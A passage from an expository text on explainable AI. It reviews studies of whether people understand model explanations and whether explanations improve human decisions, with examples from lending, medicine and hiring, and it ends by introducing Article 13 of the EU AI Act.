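If the model writes its reasons before the verdict, a tester can also edit them and let the model finish. For example, the tester could replace "one year of SQL, below the requirement" with "three years, meets the requirement". If the model still rejects Leila, the verdict probably did not depend on that sentence. Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would normally write, and that this alone may make the model behave unpredictably.

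As with the lender's midnight rule, none of these tests would expose an influence that nobody thought to vary, such as the file format of Leila's CV.

The employer could avoid much of this work by using the language model only to extract facts, such as years of SQL experience, and a published rule to decide whom to interview. A lender could similarly use a neural network only to read payslips. This approach works for facts that an applicant can verify. If the rule also used the model's rating of "communication skills", Leila could see the rating but, like Glenn Rodríguez with question 19, wouldn't know what it was based on.

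## Whether the recipient understands: user-centred evaluation

Suppose the employer runs the model twenty times on each version of Leila's application and sends her the results. The figures are all true, but Leila may still not know why the employer ran these tests or what she should do next. *User-centred evaluation* tests explanations by what the people who receive them understand and do. It can catch failures that comparing the explanation with the model would not reveal.

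A faithful explanation may be too long to take in, such as a printout of a decision tree with 4,096 leaves. It may be short but easy to misread, such as the SHAP scores that wrongly suggested to the refused applicant that paying off the debt would not be enough. It may also fail to answer the reader's question.

A failed explanation is worst when the reader doesn't notice that it failed. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes an "illusion of understanding", in which users believe they understand a model's logic when they don't. Unlike a confused applicant, one under this illusion has no reason to ask for help. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that specialists can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped to design.

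Some definitions of explainability require the recipient to understand. Chazette and colleagues, quoted in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025), call a system explainable only relative to a particular person and context, and only if the information given enables that person to understand the relevant aspect of the system. By that standard, a lender cannot know whether its letters explain its decisions until it has tested them on applicants.

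### Three levels of testing

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems*, summarise the scheme, which would apply to the imaginary lender like this:

| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
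|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | Real | Loan officers use the explanations on actual applications |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | Simplified | Online volunteers read an explanation and guess what the model decides about invented applicants |
| Functionally grounded | None | A stand-in for a human task | Software counts the rules in each explanation |

Tests further down the table are cheaper but rest on more assumptions. Counting rules is informative only if people understand shorter explanations better, which has to be established by testing people. Volunteers can show whether a sentence is clear, but they aren't waiting for a loan and may read it less anxiously or less carefully than an applicant would. The most realistic test uses loan officers doing their usual work, but so much else affects that work that it can be hard to tell what the explanation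 contributed.

### Predicting, spotting errors and giving ratings

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 studies that tested explanations on people. A common test of understanding is *forward simulation*, in which participants see the inputs of a new case and predict the model's output.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of test cases. Suppose a lender refuses only applicants with both low income and high debt, and volunteers who have read the rule "refuse if income is low" predict its decision for each of the four kinds of applicant. They will get three right, missing only the applicant with low income and normal debt. A volunteer who had read nothing and always guessed "lend" would also get three right. If half the test cases were refusals, and the other half were divided equally among the three kinds of applicant who get the loan, the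 guesser would score 50% and the reader of the rule 83%. Someone who knew the full rule would score 100%. The test cases must also come without explanations, because a sentence that begins "We refused this loan because" reveals the decision.

A second test is whether people can spot the model's errors, or notice that it relies on something it shouldn't. The students took this kind of test when they looked for the reason a model was labelling animals as wolves and noticed the snow. Forward simulation doesn't test this ability, because a volunteer could correctly predict that the lender will refuse everyone who applies after midnight without thinking this odd.

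The other usual measures are ratings, in which participants say how satisfied they are with an explanation or how far they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the system works". Ratings are quick to collect, and they show whether people are likely to tolerate an explanation. But participants may be wrong about how well they understand the system.

Rong and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they understood it when tested. Their classification lists 22 studies that measured felt understanding and 25 that tested actual understanding, but only nine that did both. Researchers can therefore use few of these studies to check whether the people who felt they understood a model actually did.

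### How seldom researchers ask

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned something like a "user evaluation" or a "human experiment". The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers collected, had tested an explanation method on people.

The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of research, and the total may include papers that only applied an existing method to new data. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten studies, the share would only be 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, of which one in five included a test of its method on users. The estimates differ widely, but by any of them, most researchers who offer people an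 explanation do not check whether people understand it.

Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several others had only two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

Mangold and colleagues examined 65 user studies published up to 2023. Only 26 measured how useful people found the explanation or how satisfied they were with it. The rest measured other things, such as trust in the system as a whole. That can be misleading, because someone may like a film recommender for its films and never read its explanations.

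The studies are also hard to compare. Researchers often wrote their own questionnaires without checking that the questions measured what they were supposed to. Only four of 28 questionnaires about trust, and one in 15 about satisfaction with the explanation, were even partly validated. Trust could mean an answer on a form in one study and a willingness to follow the system's recommendations in another, although a person can distrust a system and still follow it because their boss expects it. A lender could not learn which kind of letter applicants understand best by comparing these results.

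### Three robots that made the same moves

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, ran an experiment that shows how poorly people's opinions of an explanation can reflect what it tells them. Participants imagined they were explorers stranded on another planet, relying on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos of three robots succeeding and failing at this. The same program controlled all three robots, so they made exactly the same moves.

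In training, the program had learned to estimate how much future reward each action would bring in each situation, and it always chose the action with the highest estimate. The robots differed only in how they "thought out loud". The first gave reasons for its moves in everyday English. The second just announced each move, for example "I will move right". The third displayed the program's estimates as unlabelled numbers, so viewers could not tell what they were or which action each belonged to.

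One group was 96 American students taking a university course in AI, and the other was 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone ranked the robots from first to third on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they were, how much confidence they inspired, and how willing the participant was to give them another chance after a failure. Participants could not give ties and had to explain each ranking in writing.

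Across both groups and all five questions, the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves, and 2.66 times as great for the announcing robot as for the robot with numbers. These are ratios of odds, not probabilities. Ratios of this size would arise, for instance, if the three robots took about 64%, 25% and 11% of the first places, respectively.

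The two groups differed in ways the totals don't show. On every question, the AI students clearly preferred the robot that gave reasons to the one that made plain announcements. The online workers clearly preferred it only on friendliness, and had no clear preference between the two on the other questions. Some online workers liked the announcements because they could check that the robot was doing what it said. The students were also more favourable to the robot that gave numbers, with about 2.15 times the online workers' odds of ranking it higher.

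The AI students found the robot with numbers (NR) harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet they ranked it as more intelligent. Many wrote that the numbers showed an algorithm was at work, or that they would be useful for fixing the robot if it failed. The online workers had no clear favourite on intelligence, but some were impressed by NR because the numbers meant nothing to them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

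Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers. The students were right that an algorithm was producing the numbers, and a few guessed what they were. But the other two robots used the same algorithm, so the numbers were no evidence that this one was more intelligent. They would also have been little use for repairs, because they show which action the program rated highest but not how it arrived at that rating. The ban on ties counts against the researchers' interpretation, because it prevented anyone from giving the correct answer, which was that the robots were equally intelligent. Someone who realised this might have picked the robot with numbers for no strong reason, although the written comments suggest that many did think it was more intelligent.

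The experiment measured perceptions, and participants did not have to predict a robot's next move or repair anything, so the results cannot show who understood the robots best. A scenario with boulders and lava is also very different from a loan decision or a diagnosis, and participants had nothing at stake. The two groups had similar ages and levels of education, but students on an AI course and online workers surely differ in other ways, so AI training may not explain all of the contrast. A number with no label is also an extreme case. A default risk of 0.90 might not have the same effect if a sentence explained what it meant.

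A separate language model, trained on people's explanations, produced the top-ranked reasons. It was designed to sound like a plausible inner monologue for someone making those moves, and its reasons did not report the program's calculation. Participants enjoyed its jokes and felt it had a personality. Only the least popular of the three robots showed the values that determined its moves.

### Harm that nobody intended

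In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) introduced the term *explainability pitfall* for a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor foresaw, such as misplaced trust or an inflated idea of what the system can do. They contrast it with a *dark pattern*, a design that deliberately tricks people into acting against their own interests. Their main example is the robot experiment, whose designers had shown the numbers in good faith and did not expect them to impress anyone. The paper adds no separate evidence of how common such pitfalls are.

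A pitfall can turn into a dark pattern without any change to the explanation. Suppose the lender prints each applicant's risk to four decimal places, just to be open about it. Applicants take 0.9000 as a sign that the calculation is too exact to be wrong, and fewer of them complain. If the lender notices this and keeps the decimals to discourage complaints, it is now deceiving applicants.

Ehsan and Riedl cite research on "placebic" explanations, which give no real justification but can still make people trust a system. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) reports that merely adding explanations can make automated decisions seem fairer, and warns that companies could design explanations to win unearned trust. However, the effect on perceived fairness is not dependable, since Rong and colleagues' review found no such benefit.

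Ehsan and Riedl admit that nobody can yet predict when an explanation will backfire. They suggest testing explanations on more varied groups of people, training designers and users to recognise the danger, and designing explanations that make people stop and think. A lender could ask its loan officer, "What would the model have decided if the debt were normal?" before showing the answer. People who constantly have to think hard about explanations tend to like them less, so a company that judged its explanations by satisfaction would probably remove the question.

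### What colleagues did with the same advice

The model does not contain everything people want to know about a recommendation. In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues proposed *social transparency*, which means showing users who did what with a system's earlier recommendations, when, and why. These four details came from workshops with 21 people from technology companies. The researchers then interviewed 29 users and practitioners, eight of whom worked in sales and most of the others in cybersecurity or healthcare.

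Each participant played a salesperson quoting a client a price for software. An AI tool recommended $100 and listed the factors behind this, such as the cost price and sales targets. The participant chose a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. The interviewer then showed them how three colleagues had handled earlier recommendations. For each colleague, the participant saw their name, photograph and job, the date, whether they had followed the tool, whether the sale went through, and a comment on their reasons. One of the three was a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

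| | With the tool's explanation only | After seeing the colleagues' records |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Spread of prices (standard deviation) | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. They considered what colleagues had done and why much more important than who those colleagues were or when they had done it.

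Ehsan and colleagues interpret the changes as people setting prices more cautiously and with a better view of the situation. That is plausible, because a model trained on past sales may lack information about a client's loyalties or a budget freeze. But the scenario had no correct price, and no comparison group received some other extra information. The narrower spread could therefore mean that people had learned something useful or that they had copied the director.

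Several participants raised the second possibility. They worried about groupthink and about deferring to senior colleagues or friends, and one thought this would be especially serious in hiring. Others said that the director's discount gave them permission to offer one too. A security analyst explained that if even one colleague has done something similar, the risk is shared and acting is less frightening. People can have this kind of confidence without understanding the recommendation.

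Privacy was the other main concern. A record of who overruled the system and lost the sale helps colleagues, but a manager could also use it to assign blame. Participants suggested showing only job titles or only totals. Removing names would protect staff, but it would also prevent users from calling the colleague for more detail, which several participants said they would do. It also wouldn't stop users from deferring to senior colleagues if job titles such as "director" were still shown. A system could reduce copying by asking for the user's own decision first, as the interviewers did, although most participants still changed their price.

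For the imaginary lender, such a record would help with a problem that no explanation of the model can solve. The loan officer whose applicant expects a pay rise could see how colleagues treated similar cases and whether those borrowers repaid. But if the first few officers refused, there would be no repayments to check, and later officers might take the refusals as proof that refusing was right.

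### What doctors ask for

Recent studies in hospitals suggest that doctors want a way to check a model's predictions more than they want to see how it works inside. In a study presented in April 2026, Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following a Norwegian team that was developing a system to predict cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of babies. Early diagnosis helps because young brains adapt well to treatment, but specialists usually cannot be confident of the diagnosis until a child is one or two years old. The team tried several technical explanation methods, but none satisfied the clinicians. A simple graph of the predictions did, because they could use it to examine each prediction and compare it with their own assessment of the baby.

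Only three clinicians tested the system, on nine babies, and they saw each prediction only after they had decided on treatment. The study therefore describes how they came to trust the system, but not whether that trust was justified. Checking predictions against the usual assessment, which one clinician described as a gut feeling, also has a weakness. Doctors who trust a prediction when it matches their own impression may reject it when the system has detected something they missed.

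Intensive-care staff had similar priorities in a 2026 study from Australia. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that can warn up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. The staff wanted clear, plausible and actionable explanations, mainly in complex or unfamiliar cases and while they were still getting used to the tool. The researchers also showed them two explanation methods that gave conflicting reasons for an alert, but the conflict did not worry them much, provided the alert was accurate.

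That attitude makes sense for an alarm, since a nurse can examine the patient whatever the stated reason. But all the alerts in the exercise had already proved correct when the staff saw the explanations. On a real ward, staff would not yet know whether an alert was correct. If one explanation pointed to blood pressure and the other to breathing, the disagreement might affect what they checked first.

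In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber reports on interviews with clinicians who were generally positive about AI tools but worried about how the tools would fit into their work and affect their relationships with patients. None of these studies asked patients, who may want something different from an explanation.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of the limits of asking users what they think. Ten British radiologists used scans to judge how far lung cancer had spread in three patients. For each patient, they gave their own answer, then saw an AI recommendation, and then saw an explanation of it. They could change their answer after each step. The explanations were a heat map, a plot of features and a decision tree. The radiologists said each kind would make them more likely to adopt the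 system than one that gave no explanation. The heat map scored highest, with a median of 5 out of 5.

No AI model was involved. The researchers wrote the recommendations and explanations themselves, based on a radiologist's real reports, and altered one recommendation per participant to provoke disagreement. This was reasonable, since they wanted to compare kinds of explanation without interference from the errors of current methods. But this means the approval was for explanations of computations that never happened. All the radiologists were co-authors of the paper, which makes their enthusiasm weaker evidence. The explanations also hardly affected the work, since only one of the ten radiologists changed an answer after seeing one.

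The radiologists also rated the explanations as useful, but the statistical test only compared their ratings with 1, the lowest score on a five-point scale. Every rating of 2 or higher therefore counted in favour of the explanations.

### When people approve of a false explanation

Developers who choose the explanations users like best may choose false ones. Both the radiologists and the people who watched the robots gave high marks to explanations that did not come from the decision process. In the career-counselling experiment, most participants preferred counterfactuals, even though these led to slower plans when the timetable didn't suit the advice. A language model can produce fluent, polite reasons tailored to the reader, whatever its decision was based on.

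This objection is strong against using ratings as evidence of truth, but much weaker against testing people in general, because some tests are hard to pass with a false explanation. Refused applicants might give excellent ratings to the false explanation "Your income is too low". But if asked to predict what the lender would do with a low-income applicant whose debt is normal, most would say "refuse" and be wrong, and those who had understood the explanation better would be wrong more consistently.

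People can still pass a forward simulation test while believing a false explanation. Suppose again that the applicants from one district are exactly those with both low income and high debt. People who have read "we refuse anyone from that district" will then predict every decision correctly, although the model does not use addresses. The test exposes the false explanation only if it includes invented applicants who break the pattern, such as someone from the district with a normal income. The test's designer must either suspect beforehand that the district isn't the real reason, or check the explanation against the model before showing it to anyone.

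A lender could cheaply test whether its satisfaction scores depend on its explanations being true. It could recruit volunteers to play refused applicants, give half of them the true explanation and half a false one in the same friendly tone, and tell them afterwards which they had read. If both groups were equally satisfied, the lender would know that its scores measure the tone of an explanation rather than its truth.

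## Whether explanations lead to better decisions

A loan officer can understand an explanation and still make the wrong decision. Often a model only gives advice, which a person accepts or rejects. *Overreliance* means following the advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both, and explanations ought to help because wrong advice should come with reasons that look wrong.

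Suppose a system advises the officer on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. An officer who always follows it makes 80 correct decisions without reading anything. For an officer who sometimes overrules it, the number of correct decisions is

80 − (correct advice rejected) + (wrong advice rejected)

Overruling therefore pays only if the officer rejects more of the 20 errors than of the 80 correct answers. Some invented officers might score as follows:

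| Officer | Correct advice rejected (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrules a random fifth of the advice | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Uses judgement, sees only the advice | 8 | 10 | 82 |
| Uses judgement, also sees a persuasive explanation | 4 | 6 | 82 |

With the persuasive explanation, the score stays at 82, but the officer accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 10, so overreliance rises from 50% to 70%. If an experiment reported only overall accuracy, the explanation would appear to have no effect.

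### More agreement, right or wrong

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the systems in these experiments were much more accurate than the people using them. In one, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the system and 75% for people with the system's help. When the gap is this wide, anything that makes people follow the system more often will raise their accuracy, so an explanation can help even if they haven't read it.

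Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers and had about 100 complete each version of each task. The tasks were judging whether beer or book reviews were positive and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Assisted participants saw the system's answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words that LIME identified as evidence for the answer.

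On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence score did better than either, at 89%. When LIME's highlights were added, their accuracy was 88%. No explanation, even one written by a person, significantly improved on showing the confidence score in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the suggested answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the last row of the table.

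The researchers also tried showing the evidence for a second answer whenever the system was unsure. People became less willing to accept doubtful advice, but they still had to find a better answer, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

An experiment has to include wrong advice to show whether explanations help people judge advice or just make them follow it more. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study used only cases in which the advice was correct, so either effect could have produced the benefit.

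### Clinicians with a biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in the medical journal JAMA with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image explanations. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

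| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, explanations recovered about two points of accuracy, which could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain, and even a 7.2-point gain would not make up for the harm done by the bias.

According to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant features such as bone density. Explanations are supposed to expose this kind of fault. But they only help clinicians who realise that the model relied on the highlighted patch of bone, remember that bone density is no sign of pneumonia, and then discount a prediction that may have seemed reasonable.

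The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study with similar results, one of only eight it rated as having a low risk of bias. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% after also seeing a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might have come from looking at the scan again, since they saw the map last.

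### Fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis

A language model can give reasons that are much easier to read than a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested their effect on 623 people with no medical background. Participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier's advice was right for 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or reasons written by the language model GPT-4V. These reasons were post-hoc explanations, because GPT-4V wrote them to support an answer the classifier had already given.

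| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Answer and confidence only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the classifier was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All 12 photographs | +4.8 | +7.7 |

Written reasons gave the best overall result of the four kinds of advice, but only because the classifier was usually right. They raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the classifier was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written reasons would lower overall accuracy with any classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time. A missed cancer and a needless visit to the doctor also count equally in overall accuracy, and most of the improvement from AI advice came from recognising harmless moles.

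In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the mistake by writing that one half of the mole did not match the other. This reason sounds plausible because asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, but someone without training can't tell how much asymmetry should cause concern. When the advice was correct, participants did better with written reasons than with heat maps or similar images, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as low quality. Participants seem to have responded more to the fluent writing than to the medical content.

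Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name a skin disease without a list of options. The doctors' accuracy rose from 11.5% to 33% with AI advice, and experienced doctors benefited even when the AI was wrong. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". That is plausible, but the experiments are weak evidence for it because the two groups did different tasks and the doctors' accuracy without AI was too low to fall much.

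### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

Heat maps and written reasons can both misrepresent the model, so perhaps people would make better decisions with a model they could read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices in New York.

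In the first experiment, one group estimated apartment prices without help, and the others saw a linear model's predictions. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either all its weights or none. For ordinary apartments, every version predicted the same rounded price, so any differences between the groups that saw the model had to come from how the researchers presented it. Participants in these groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then made their own estimate.

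People who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it by the test of forward simulation. But they followed it no more closely than people shown the eight-input model as a black box followed that model, even though the two-input model was more accurate than they were and following it would have helped.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

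This qualifies the argument for readable models from the pneumonia research. Doctors could notice that asthma appeared to protect patients because they examined the model before anyone used it on new cases. The apartment model's weights were reasonable for most homes and failed only for an unusual one, and lay people had to notice this while also making an estimate. A readable model may therefore help people audit it without helping them use it for individual decisions.

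Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers distracted participants from the apartment's strange layout. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants in a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A lender could similarly warn its officers when an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data, and they would find that warning easier to act on than a list of weights.

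### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people ignore explanations when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. Someone who wants to know whether highlighted words represent a beer review fairly has to read the review. At that point the person could have judged it without help, so anyone trying to save effort just accepts the answer. On this view, people check advice when

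cost of checking < (chance that the advice is wrong) × (value of correcting it)

though they weigh these things up roughly and often without noticing.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time, about as often as people found it themselves. The explanation was a line from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

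The line made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, where tracing a line is much quicker than solving the maze. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", were no better than giving the answer alone, because following them across the maze was hard work. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

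The researchers also varied the reward for a correct answer. When advice is wrong a fifth of the time, a check that catches every error is worth 0.2 cents on average if a correct answer pays one cent, and 10 cents if it pays 50. People accepted wrong advice less often when the reward was higher.

These results show that overreliance is not inevitable, but a maze is an ideal case. No valid path leads to a wrong exit, so every mistake left a visible flaw in the explanation. A lender, however, can wrongly refuse a loan and still give accurate reasons, such as the applicant's low income.

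### Making people think first

Designers can also add a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that pushes people to think carefully about advice, for instance by making them wait before they see an explanation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such features in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the features reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on correct advice. The imaginary loan officer could move from the bottom row of the table back to the row above it. Overreliance would fall from 70% to 50%, but the officer would reject four more correct answers and still score 82. This would be an improvement only if accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting correct ones.

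Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and doctors did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own decision. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model. Those who could see its weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Working through each apartment unaided may have helped them notice the extra bathrooms.

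Buçinca's participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An officer who has to decide every case before seeing the advice also saves little work by using the system. If each explanation takes 30 seconds to read, a doctor who sees 40 patients a day spends 20 minutes reading them, including in all the cases where the advice was right. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026), a study of ophthalmologists in the journal *Human Factors*, examines how explanations affect efficiency as well as diagnostic accuracy.

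### Pooling the experiments

A single experiment can give a misleading result, so researchers combine the results of many in a meta-analysis. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The same researchers returned to the question in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures.

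Both analyses measure effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
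| People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People perform better with AI advice than without it, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and they suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations.

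Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI's advice.

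The 2026 analysis found a link between explanations and larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002), which seems to contradict the earlier result. But the finding is exploratory. It comes from comparing experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways. The researchers also examined many other features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

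Even if explanations did cause the larger gains, they might have done so by making people follow the AI's advice more often. The AI was clearly better than people at the decision tasks in this analysis, so following it more often would have raised their scores. Evidence that explanations help people reject bad advice would have to come from comparing people assisted by the AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues report no link between explanations and better results on that comparison, which only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed. Dividing up the work was linked to better results on both measures, which is mildly encouraging for a lender that uses a neural network to read payslips and a published rule to decide on loans.

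### What the person can check

The results are fairly consistent with the idea that explanations help when they let a person verify the answer. A line drawn through a large maze lets a person check the solution. A heat map shows a radiologist which area of the image influenced the network, but not whether the shadow there is a tumour. The apartment model's weights showed exactly how it calculated a price without showing whether anyone would pay it. GPT-4V's remark about asymmetry gave lay people a reason they had no way to assess.

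In Bansal and colleagues' book-review task, unlike in their other two tasks, explaining the suggested answer raised participants' accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong, compared with showing the system's confidence. Most of the system's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants could see that the advice was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less.

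This account could become circular if researchers called an explanation checkable only after finding that it had helped. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this by predicting the results beforehand and varying how hard it was to check. Applying the account to the other experiments means interpreting them after the fact, and those experiments also differ in ways other than how easy the advice was to check.

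An explanation can help people check an AI's answer without being faithful to how the AI reached it. The line through the maze would be just as useful if the AI had guessed the exit and drawn the line afterwards, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. The apartment model's weights were perfectly faithful, but they did not help people catch its largest mistake. A lender may therefore need a different explanation to help its officers make better decisions than to tell applicants the truth about how it decided.

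People can confirm that a stated reason is true without checking whether the decision is right. A recruiter who confirms that Leila has only one year of SQL may accept her rejection with more confidence, even if someone with her skills would do the job well.

When loan officers and parole boards have to act on a prediction, they can check its inputs and reasoning but not whether it is correct. An explanation that prominently displayed the answer to question 19 could have led Glenn Rodríguez's parole board to compare that answer with his disciplinary record, but no explanation could have shown that the resulting prediction was correct.

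### Officials, doctors and the people they decide about

None of the experiments described here involved judges, parole commissioners or loan officers. Most participants worked online for a few minutes, and the researchers knew the right answers. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could discover when the system tended to fail. A loan officer doesn't find out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

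Officials also face different incentives from participants in experiments. An officer who overrules the system and approves a loan that fails may have to justify the decision, while one who follows bad advice can blame the system. Participants lose a few cents for a mistake, whether they followed the system or overruled it. The systems in the experiments were also wrong unusually often, in a fifth or a sixth of cases in several studies. If a real system makes two mistakes in 100 cases, each check is much less likely to find one, and an official with a long queue may stop checking. This matters for laws, such as the EU AI Act, that rely on human oversight to catch mistakes.

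Doctors usually have more ways to check advice than the experiments allowed. They can examine the patient or order another test, and an explanation might help by suggesting which test to order. But a doctor who follows advice for years may lose the skill needed to question it. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't cover such long-term effects.

The experiments also measure only how well the decision-maker performs. An explanation that did not make a loan officer more accurate could still show an applicant that the lender had recorded someone else's debt as theirs. Applicants know the facts of their own case, so they can easily check them, and they have far more to gain from a correction than the officer does. Rodríguez spotted the wrong answer in his own file, although the parole board had the same form.

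## What Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main rule on opaque decision software, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make them understandable to the organisations that use them. It does not require anyone to give information to applicants, although a refused applicant may be the person best able to spot a mistake in the file. The Act became law in 2024, but Article 13 does not apply until December 2027.

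### Whom the article binds

A *high-risk AI system* is one that the Act subjects to special duties because of how it is used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. The *provider* is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation or professional that uses it under its own authority. If a software company sells the imaginary lender its loan model, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The loan applicant is an affected person and is not entitled to anything under Article 13.

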